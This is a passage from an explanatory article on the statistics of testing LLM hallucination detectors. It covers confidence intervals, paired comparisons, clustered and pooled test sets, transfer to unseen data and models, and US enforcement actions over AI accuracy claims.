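The approximations are fairly accurate. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.893. The full count gives a standard error of 0.032, and the approximations give 0.033. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with a more elaborate method on 40 sets of results from drug research. The two agreed closely, with the largest differences on sets with only 8 and 16 positives.

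The number of cases in the rarer class limits how precisely a test can estimate AUROC. With 10 positives and 190 controls, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.077. Increasing the controls to 1,900 reduces the standard error by less than 0.001.

A test can therefore include many questions and still have too few right or wrong answers to measure a detector precisely. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small language models, with 200 trivia questions for each model. One model got 12 questions right and the other got 5. Each AUROC compares about 190 wrong answers with at most 12 right ones, and the 95% intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide.

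The paper nevertheless concludes that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, because the correlation between the two rankings is −0.80. Its intervals don't support this. On the second model, the best and worst of the four detectors are only 0.036 apart. With only four detectors, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The safe conclusion is that the test was too small to rank the detectors on either model. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the bootstrap that produced them had only five right answers to draw from.

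Published intervals are also wider for smaller datasets. *OpenHalDet* reports an AUROC of 0.762, with an interval of 0.741 to 0.782, for a detector that asks the model to evaluate its own answers on a large set of trivia questions. On a much smaller dataset, the same detector scores 0.867, but the interval is 0.726 to 0.970, so the higher score is not evidence of better performance.

In their own results, Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't count an AUROC above 0.85 as reliably high if its confidence interval extends below 0.80. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a detector that scores exactly 0.85 needs about 117 positives and 117 controls to meet that standard.

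### Trying many detectors on one small test

Each of these intervals applies to a single detector chosen in advance, but teams usually try several detectors, or several prompts for the same detector, and report the best result.

A program that flags cases by tossing a coin has a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right. If a team tries 20 such programs, the chance that at least one of them scores 15 or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0207)²⁰, or 34%. That program would appear at least 75% accurate, although its expected accuracy on new cases is only 50%.

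Real candidates are better than coins, but luck inflates their scores in the same way. If the company tried 10 versions of its prompt, each 80% accurate and making errors independently, there would be a 51% chance that at least one got 19 or more right. Versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same cases, so they count as fewer than 10 independent tries and the chance is lower.

Arawjo describes a developer using 30 test cases to choose between 8 models and 5 prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairwise comparisons. Even if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the 40 combinations scored 70% or higher.

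Separate development and final test sets avoid the problem, as long as only the winner runs on the final set. A team with only one set can instead require stronger evidence the more versions it tries. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals on small tests, replaces the usual 5% risk of a false positive with 1 − 0.95^(1/*k*) for each of *k* tries. With 20 tries, this is 0.26%, so a detector tested on 20 cases would have to get at least 17 right to show that it is better than a coin flip. The team has to count every version it tried, including the ones it abandoned.

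### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Suppose two detectors judge the same 50 cases, and one gets 45 right and the other 40. The 10-point gap is less decisive than it looks, because it comes from only 11 cases. The first detector got 8 of those right and the second got the other 3. On the remaining 39 cases, both detectors were right (37 cases) or both were wrong (2 cases), so those cases don't help show which is better.

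If the detectors were equally good, each of those 11 cases would be equally likely to go either way. An exact McNemar test computes the chance that 11 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165)/2¹¹ = 0.23

The numbers in brackets count the ways the losing side can win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 11 cases. A gap this large would therefore arise by luck in nearly a quarter of such comparisons. Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-*p*, which corrects the test's tendency to be too cautious by counting only half the probability of the exact split observed. It gives 0.15 here, which is still weak evidence.

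With the same proportions on 100 cases, the split would be 16 to 6, and the two versions of the test would give p-values of 0.052 and 0.035, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. A team should therefore choose which version to use before it looks at the results. On 150 cases, with a split of 24 to 9, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.014.

Two accuracy figures are not enough to run this test. If the first detector had been right on every case the second got right, plus five more, the accuracies would still be 45 and 40 out of 50, but the split would be 5 to 0 and the exact *p*-value would be 0.06. Publishing each detector's verdict on every case lets other people run the test.

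Pairing helps because cases that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for another, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. Anthropic reports that leading language models' scores on individual questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests, and calls the gain in precision free. AUROCs benefit too. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to use the correlation *r* between two AUROCs from the same cases:

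SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With 25 positives and 25 controls, two detectors' AUROCs near 0.85 each have a standard error of 0.056. If *r*, the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, is zero, the AUROCs have to differ by about 0.15 before the difference is convincing. If *r* is 0.5, a difference of about 0.11 is enough.

Two detectors may differ in performance even if their intervals overlap. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares hallucination detectors on several datasets, and on every dataset the top detector's interval overlaps at least one competitor's. That is a good reason to distrust the exact ranking, but a paired comparison might still separate some of the detectors because they all judged the same answers. On one dataset, the winner also depended on how the results from five parts of the data were combined.

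### Two hundred cases from ten templates

People often enlarge a test by writing a few templates and filling in the blanks. For example, "What is the hotel limit in [city]?" becomes 20 cases when filled in with 20 cities. If the detector gets one right, it will probably get the rest right too, so the later cases add little information.

Statisticians measure this with the within-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if cases from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the detector always gets a whole template right or a whole template wrong. With *m* cases per template, *n* cases are worth

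*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 200 cases from 10 templates with ρ = 0.3, this is 200/6.7, or about 30. If the detector got 190 of them right, the ordinary Wilson interval would be 91% to 97%. An interval based on 30 cases is 81% to 99%.

Generating more cases from the same 10 templates hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.3 between cases from the same template, 2,000 cases give an effective sample size of 33, and adding more cases can never raise it above 10/0.3. Writing 10 more templates would double the effective sample size.

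Clusters also arise without templates, for example when five employees ask about the same hotel limit or when 30 questions concern one document. Anthropic found that on popular tests, standard errors that account for clusters can be more than three times as large as those that ignore them. If the standard error triples, the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The same problem arises in medicine when several scans come from one patient. The Hanley–McNeil formula may then understate the uncertainty, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*.

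Running the 20 scenarios 10 times each produces 200 verdicts, but the sample is still 20 scenarios. The repetition is useful if the detector's output varies between runs, because averaging reduces that variation. It doesn't show how the detector would do on new scenarios.

Anthropic recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval to account for similarity within each cluster. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the resulting intervals were still too narrow when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own difficulty was accurate at every test size. A team with 10 templates should probably report results for each template and treat any overall interval as rough.

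### How many cases to collect

To plan a test, a team can run the textbook formula backwards. If it expects a share *p* and wants to know it to within ± *d*, it needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or 139. If the detector caught 125 of the 139, the Wilson interval would be 84% to 94%, so the formula is accurate enough for planning at this size.

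*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* explains that the same formula works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, but the meaning of *n* changes. It is the number of positive cases for sensitivity, negative cases for specificity, and flagged cases for precision. Measuring a precision near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes 385 flagged cases.

Buderer's formula divides the number of positives needed by the base rate to give the number of inputs that people have to check, on average, to find them. *Validity and Predictive Performance of Mini Nutritional Assessment Tool for Institutionalized Elders* used it to plan a test of a malnutrition questionnaire in Ethiopian care homes. About half of the residents were expected to be malnourished, so 143 people were enough to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 points. At a base rate of 5%,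 the same precision would have required about 1,460 people.

The table applies the formula to a detector with a sensitivity near 90%.

| Margin | Positives needed | Inputs to check at a 5% base rate | Inputs to check at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 700 | 3,500 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 17,300 | 86,500 |

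Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. These numbers are for a single sensitivity figure, so if the company wants separate figures for missing facts and conflicts, it needs 139 cases of each. If the cases come in clusters, it has to multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster.

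Comparing two detectors requires a separate sample-size calculation. A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If two detectors disagree on 22% of cases, as in the example above, it takes about 170 cases to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy with 80% power, and about 1,900 to detect a 3-point difference. Anthropic points out that a team may learn from this calculation that a planned comparison isn't worth running.

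### Getting more from each label

Enriched sampling, the weighted method the company used earlier on its flagged and unflagged questions, can make most of those 2,780 labels unnecessary. The groups it samples from don't have to be based on the detector's own flags.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 questions, of which 500 are bad. A quick screen, such as a search for passages with low similarity to the question, marks 1,000 questions as suspicious, including 450 of the bad ones. The company labels 500 of the marked questions and 500 of the unmarked ones.

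| Group | Questions | Bad inputs | Labelled | Bad inputs found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 225 | 2 |
| Other | 9,000 | 50 | 500 | 3 | 18 |

If the detector catches 90% of the bad inputs in both groups, these 1,000 labels estimate its sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. Random sampling would take 2,780 labels to reach the same precision.

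The saving shrinks if the detector and the screen miss the same inputs. If the detector catches 94% of the bad inputs in the suspicious group but only half of those in the other group, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the margin grows to 8 points because more of the misses are in the group where each label counts 18 times. The screen should therefore use a different signal from the detector.

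Using the detector's own flags as the screen helps much less with sensitivity. In the earlier example of 10,000 logged questions, the company labelled 300 flagged questions and 470 others and estimated a sensitivity of 60%, with a margin of about 12 points. A plain random sample of 770 questions would have had a margin of 13 points. The flags helped more with precision. Labelling 300 flagged questions gave a margin of 5 points for precision, while the random sample would have contained only about 46 flagged questions and given a margin of 13 points.

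An LLM judge can also make a small number of human labels more useful. Arawjo adapts a method called prediction-powered inference, in which the judge scores every case and people label a random subset. The method estimates the judge's average error from the subset and subtracts it from the overall result. For example, a detector's accuracy might be 92% on 2,000 cases according to the judge's labels. On the 100 cases that people also labeled, it might be 90% according to the judge's labels and 86% according to the human labels. The simplest version of the correction subtracts this 4-point difference from 92%, which gives 88%.

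The value of the judge depends on ρ², here the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With *h* human labels and *N* cases in total, the human labels are worth about

*h* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *h*/*N*)]

With 100 human labels, 2,000 cases and ρ² = 0.4, the effective sample size is 161. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Even a good judge saves fewer labels than people might hope, but skipping the correction is worse. In Arawjo's simulations, tests run on raw judge scores often found differences that did not exist, even when the judge agreed closely with people.

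### What 20 cases are good for

A small test is much better at showing that a detector is bad than at showing that it is good. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% would catch 6 or fewer of 10 positive cases only 1.3% of the time, so a team that requires 90% can reject a detector that misses 4 or more of 10. This rule would reject a detector with a sensitivity of 50% about 83% of the time, before the team paid for 1,000 labels. It would also pass many detectors with a sensitivity of 70%, so passing means only that a larger test is worth the money.

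Twenty cases will also usually expose a common fault. A problem that affects 14% of cases has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 20 random cases, while a problem that affects 2% has a 33% chance. Developers can start fixing a failure after seeing it once, without a confidence interval. The company's most useful result was the conflict its detector missed, because the developers can read the two documents and work out why the detector missed it.

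## Pooled scores and performance on unseen scenarios

A test that pools different kinds of input can give a misleading score, even with thousands of cases, because a detector can score well just by learning which kinds usually lead to bad outputs.

Suppose the company opens an office in Nantes and has uploaded few of that office's documents. A test contains 100 questions from Nantes, 90 of which can't be answered from the documents, and 100 from head office, 10 of which can't. A rule that flags every question from Nantes catches 90 of the 100 unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 answerable ones, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within each office, the rule treats every question the same, so its AUROC is 0.50.

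The overall AUROC rests on 10,000 pairs of a positive case and a control.

| Positive case from | Control from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nantes | Head office | 8,100 | 100% |
| Nantes | Nantes | 900 | 50% (ties) |
| Head office | Head office | 900 | 50% (ties) |
| Head office | Nantes | 100 | 0% |

Only 18% of the pairs test whether the rule can tell a bad question from a sound one from the same office. A detector that ranked all Nantes questions above all head-office ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.88 even if its AUROC within each office were 0.40, which is worse than chance.

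The rule uses real information, since questions from Nantes are more likely to be unanswerable while the documents are missing. But the company didn't need a detector to know that, and the rule can't identify the 10 Nantes questions that have an answer. It also stops working once the company uploads the documents. If only 10 of the 100 Nantes questions are then unanswerable, the rule's overall AUROC falls to 0.50 and its precision falls from 90% to 10%.

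### A rule that nearly matched the leading detector

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found this problem in published results on RAGTruth. The dataset's responses come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record (data-to-text). Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

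ReDeEP was the leading detector on RAGTruth at the time. It uses the model's internals to estimate how much an answer draws on the supplied text and on the model's memory, and treats heavy use of memory as a warning sign. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags all data-to-text answers and no others.

| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | All tasks | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
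| Task rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A second version of ReDeEP reached 0.75 overall. The rule also did slightly better than SAPLMA, the trained probe described earlier, which scored 0.70.

The published figures are consistent with a test set of 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. On such a test set, the rule has a sensitivity of 123/226 and a specificity of 197/224, which average 0.71. If we pair each answer that contains a hallucination with each answer that doesn't, 73% of the pairs compare answers from different tasks. If ReDeEP's four AUROCs were all computed from the same scores, it ranked about 80% of those pairs correctly, but only 55% of the pairs within a task.

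A detector that reads activations can easily learn to identify the task. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON records, and a simple classifier on Llama's activations identified those prompts perfectly. The activations also seem to carry some information about hallucination, because another simple classifier scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the three tasks. Its overall score was higher, at 0.80. These results are for the best layer, so even the scores within tasks may be a little high.

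The same rule works on models that hallucinate much less. It scored 0.78 on GPT-4, which hallucinated in 28% of its data-to-text answers and in less than 8% of its other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that the paper that introduced RAGTruth reported results for each task separately. Some later papers pooled them.

Base rates differ even more in other benchmarks. In *HalluScan*, small models hallucinated on 93% of the questions about common misconceptions, 74% of the search questions and 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions. If the three sets were equally large, a program that scored answers only by which set the question came from would have an overall AUROC of 0.91. The detectors' average AUROC within each set was between 0.55 and 0.66.

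Answers can also be grouped by features other than task, such as length. Agnimo and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth answers. When they divided the answers into five groups by length, the AUROC averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 within the groups. Grouping by length causes some of this drop by itself, because lengths vary less within a group, but the result shows that an overall score can come mostly from differences between short and long answers.

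Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is in any category. Suppose a detector gives missing facts a score of 0.9 and their controls 0.7, but gives conflicts 0.5 and their controls 0.3. It separates cases from controls perfectly within each category, yet with equal numbers of each its overall AUROC is 0.75, because the controls for missing facts score higher than the conflicts. The low pooled score is useful here because it shows that no single threshold suits both categories. Separate thresholds would fix the problem if the system can tell which category a case belongs to.

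### Detectors on data they have not seen

A detector that scores well in every category of a test may still fail on a category missing from the test. Researchers study this by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, which they call transfer.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, and the researchers conclude that none of the methods does better than chance on new data.

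That conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the low scores have other explanations. ReDeEP also scored 0.52 on SQuAD in the paper's ordinary results, so it fails there with or without transfer. Three of the other AUROCs appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In related tests, one of these detectors has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 whenever it flags every answer. A detector whose threshold no longer fits the new data can therefore get 0.50 even if it still ranks the cases well. The best evidence of a real failure is SAPLMA's 0.55, which seems to be based on scores.

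Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report much better transfer. (Their detector is unrelated to the probe called DRIFT in *PARALLAX*.) They trained a small network on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. They used the same layer throughout to avoid tuning on the test sets.

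### Why some detectors transfer

Bhatnagar's datasets are more alike than those in the other study. All four contain factual questions that the model answers from memory, and a positive case is always a wrong answer. Three call for short answers and the fourth is multiple choice. RAGTruth contains long answers, and a positive case is one that goes beyond the source, even if what it adds is true. In the SQuAD test, answers were short, and a language model labelled them by comparing them with a reference.

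Several other studies from 2026 help test this explanation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) built detectors from a few of a model's neurons and tested whether they transferred between sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the same kind of detector in six fields, including law, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) took a detector built on trivia and tested it on reading comprehension, and Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on three parts of HaluEval.

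| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Trivia | Biomedical questions | 0.87 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Trivia | Search questions | 0.72 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins* | Trivia | Reading comprehension | 0.61–0.85 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.84–0.94 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
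| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.64–0.70 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | One of six fields | The other five | 0.56 on average |

(The 0.61 is for Llama and follows from the published average over three models.)

Detectors mostly transfer well between sets of factual questions, but less well as the tasks become less alike. Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors averaged 0.78 in the field they were trained on but lost most of their ability elsewhere. The main exceptions were law and science, where detectors trained on one scored about 0.70 to 0.72 on the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields use the same kind of logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tests are multiple choice.

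Some detectors did far worse than chance in a new field. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as a sign that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two fields. But the detector may only have learned to recognise the answer "yes". If "yes" is usually wrong in one test and usually right in the other, it would rank the answers in the second test backwards. Some test groups also had as few as 26 cases, so extreme scores can be partly luck.

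Two datasets for the same task can differ too much for a detector trained on one to work well on the other. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, yet the probes trained on it did worse on HaluEval's summaries than on its dialogue. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) used three question-answering datasets, training detectors on two and testing them on the third, and got a clearly useful result on only one of the three. The paper suggests that the datasets differed too much in answer format and in the kinds of error they contained.

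Performance on unseen datasets also depends on the detector. *TriLens* (2026) tested three detectors on every pairing of four datasets, including SQuAD and HaluEval. Its own detector averaged 0.85 on datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 0.68 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA's earlier score of 0.55, when it was trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, therefore depended partly on that pair of datasets.

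Another possible explanation is that narrowly defined errors are easier to recognise in new settings. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for specific kinds of hallucination and accept that such detectors may transfer better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers to general questions and the same score on medical questions, which were not in its training data.

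These probes also transferred between long and short answers, but better from long to short. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short ones. When both were tested on long answers, the probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower. A company whose assistant writes long answers therefore shouldn't rely on a detector trained on short trivia answers, even though they are much cheaper to label.

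It is hard to tell how much the narrow definition contributed, because no study here changed the definition while keeping the data and method the same. The 70B probe also scored 0.86 on maths problems, where errors aren't invented names or dates, so it had learned something broader than its definition. It had about 25,000 training examples, roughly ten times as many as RAGTruth has for each model. The same automatic process also labelled the general and medical answers, so a bias shared by the probe and the labels could raise both scores. There is more evidence that the similarity of the datasets matters, and a company should expect the largest drop when the form of the answers or the meaning of "positive" changes.

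### Moving a detector to another model

In one kind of transfer between models, a probe stays attached to its own model while that model processes text written by another. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models and found that AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUROC on its own model's text.

In the other, researchers apply a probe trained on one model's activations to another model's. *CHORD* (2026) tried this with three models of about the same size, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, and performance fell to near chance. That is unsurprising, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same dimension for the same thing.

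If the company replaces the model behind its assistant, it can therefore retrain its probe on the new model, or keep the old probe and run the new model's answers through the old model. The second option saves labelling but takes extra computing, and it may miss errors that fall outside the old model's knowledge. A retrained probe may work less well on the new model. In *OpenHalDet*, which trains detectors separately for each model and dataset, a probe called SEP had an AUROC of 0.74 on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.51 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

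### Three averages and three winners

A company that tests every category still has to decide how to combine the results, and that choice can change which detector ranks first. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tests detectors that mark the hallucinated words in an answer. It has 6,461 answers from six tasks, and its main measure is F1 on the marked words. About 41% of the answers come from RAGTruth, which two of the detectors were also trained on.

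The first and last columns below come from the published results, and the two in the middle from recombining the scores for each task.

| Detector | Average of six tasks | Average of all answers | Average without the two tasks that use only RAGTruth | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | **0.52** | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.48 | **0.56** | 0.36 | 0.20 |
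| GPT-5 mini with a prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.46** | **0.40** |

A different detector scores highest on each average. Averaging over all answers favours LettuceDetect because 56% of the answers are summaries, the task on which it did best of the three. The official average weights every task equally, so it favours detectors that do very well on RAGTruth's two tasks.

The official winner scored 0.84 and 0.87 on RAGTruth's summaries and questions, but only 0.32 to 0.44 on the benchmark's four other sets of summaries and questions. Some of that gap reflects the data. FAVA, a detector that had not trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.76 on its summaries, probably because most of them are sound and a detector gets a perfect score on a sound answer by flagging nothing. GPT-5 mini makes a fairer comparison. The official winner beat it by more than 0.25 on both RAGTruth sets but scored lower on three of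 the other four.

Detectors can also learn how common hallucinations were in their training data. Hallucinations appeared in 96% of the examples used to train PsiloQA, another detector in the benchmark. PsiloQA flags too much on other data, scoring 0.56 on a set of questions with many hallucinations and 0.07 on RAGTruth's questions, where they are rare. Choosing a new threshold on a few hundred labelled cases might fix some of this, but it can't help a detector that no longer ranks cases with hallucinations above those without.

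### Testing one category at a time

The company should report results for each category, along with its number of cases and its controls. Small categories will have wide confidence intervals, which is a reason to collect more cases rather than merge categories. An AUROC for conflicts should compare conflicting inputs only with controls that resemble them. If the company also publishes an overall AUROC, it should show alongside it the score of a rule that uses only each case's category, like the one that scored 0.71 on RAGTruth.

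An evaluation should also name the detector's worst category, because detectors with the same average can have different weaknesses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained probes SAPLMA and PRISM both average 0.76 over the eight kinds of task in *OpenHalDet*. SAPLMA's lowest score is 0.67, on summaries, and PRISM's is 0.61, on multilingual questions.

The lowest true AUROCs in that benchmark may be lower than the reported ones. Many of the more than 500 AUROCs in its main results are close to 0.50, but none is below it, even though useless detectors should fall below 0.50 about half the time. One possible reason is that the benchmark reversed any score that ranked cases backwards, in which case ReDeEP's 0.40 on data-to-text would appear as 0.60. A company can't do this with live questions, because it doesn't know the right verdicts, so it should decide before testing whether a high score signals a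 right or a wrong answer.

The developers next test how well the detector works on a category it wasn't built for. They leave one category out, including its controls, and use the others to train the detector, write its prompt and choose its threshold. They then test it on the category they left out, and repeat this for each category. The table shows what the company might find.

| Category | Share of bad inputs in the logs | Sensitivity | Sensitivity when left out |
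|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 60% | 92% | 70% |
| False premise | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| Unclear question | 15% | 80% | 45% |
| Conflicting documents | 5% | 55% | 30% |

The average sensitivity is 78% if every category counts equally and 87% if the company weights each category by its share of the logs. The second figure estimates what share of the bad inputs staff now send will be caught, and the first is less affected by changes in what staff ask. Either is acceptable if the company states the weighting and also publishes the 55% sensitivity for conflicts. False-alarm rates need a similar table.

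The last column roughly estimates how well the detector will perform on kinds of bad input that nobody has thought of yet. In this example, the detector recognises false premises almost as well without being trained on any, but it needs training examples to recognise unclear questions as well. The column underestimates performance on the four categories in the table, because the finished detector will be trained on all of them.

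Detectors that need no training should go through the same procedure, because people still choose their settings. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. If the detector is a prompt, leaving out conflicts means removing every instruction and example about conflicts.

Published transfer scores aren't always comparable, because papers hold out different numbers of datasets from training. *Prompt Embedding Probes* trains on all but one of its datasets, while *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) trains on one and tests on the other five, which is usually harder. The latter also averages the scores of trained and untrained detectors over the same five test sets to compare them fairly.

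Finally, the company should retest when either the model or the questions change. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 measures of uncertainty on four datasets and three models. When only the dataset changed, any two measures kept the same order about 55% of the time, little more than chance. When only the model changed, they did so 65% to 86% of the time. A change in what staff ask can therefore matter more than a new model, and it is easier to overlook. The company could label a small random sample from its logs every month and compare the mix of categories with the mix in its test. It should also retest after events it knows will change the mix, such as uploading the Nantes documents.

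## What a report of detection accuracy should contain

The company with the document assistant announced that its detector was "95% accurate" but published nothing about the test behind the figure. US authorities have already acted against two companies, one of them a detector seller, over accuracy claims.

### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sells a program that predicts whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Its website advertised 98% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed an order against the company in April 2025 and made it final that August.

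According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado never tested it on the marketing copy that its customers submit. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. The model was 98.3% accurate on academic text. On a mixture of human and AI text from outside academia, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

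Workado advertised its accuracy figure to people who write blog posts, but the figure came from the students' test on research abstracts. Testing more abstracts would not have shown how accurate the detector was on blog posts. The test was good in other ways, since the students used large datasets, left out the texts they had trained on, and had no stake in Workado's sales.

The FTC made a smaller mistake in its April announcement of the case, which called the 53% an "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and compared the detector to a coin toss. The complaint shows that 53.2% is the sensitivity. If the 74.5% accuracy comes from the same test and half of its texts were human-written, the specificity was about 96%, since (53.2% + 95.8%)/2 = 74.5%. A coin would wrongly flag half of the human texts, while this detector would have flagged about 4%. The detector missed nearly half of the AI-written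 texts it was sold to find, but anyone worried about false accusations would want to know the specificity too.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The evidence must meet the field's generally accepted standards for quality, quantity and timeliness. Qualified people must have run and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

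Workado must also keep the records behind any claim, including:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its measures
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each class
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the product's expected use
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong verdicts

For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts that claim. Without this requirement, a company could run six tests, keep only the best one, and still have good records for a misleading figure.

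The order sets no minimum number of cases and doesn't require an outside tester. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to publish its detector's performance, but the FTC declined. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order doesn't include it. Workado therefore has to keep the evidence, but customers may never see it.

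The order binds only Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. But the ban on deceptive practices that the FTC relied on applies much more widely, so other sellers of detectors have reason to read the list of records.

### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and settled in September 2024 without a fine.

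Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that, for five years, Pieces must either disclose what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor. The audit option seems too generous, because an auditor could confirm the rate, but a hospital would still not know what it meant without a definition of "severe". Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) adds that the company must tell customers about known limitations and misuses.

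Pieces denies wrongdoing. In a statement printed in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it says that it reported its rate accurately and that the settlement doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also says it used an independently developed system to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity because no industry-wide system exists. The settlement didn't establish the true rate.

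By the rule of three, people would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support the claim. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours. If they found one severe hallucination, they would need to check about 470,000 summaries in total.

These numbers hold only if the checkers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports an upper limit of 2 in 100,000, and the original limit of 1 in 100,000 would require 600,000 summaries. An automatic checker would save most of the labour, but somebody would first have to measure what fraction of severe errors it catches.

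The number of summaries a system has generated does not show how many were checked for errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, those summaries would include about 54 severe hallucinations, and a busy ward might not notice or report the ones it received.

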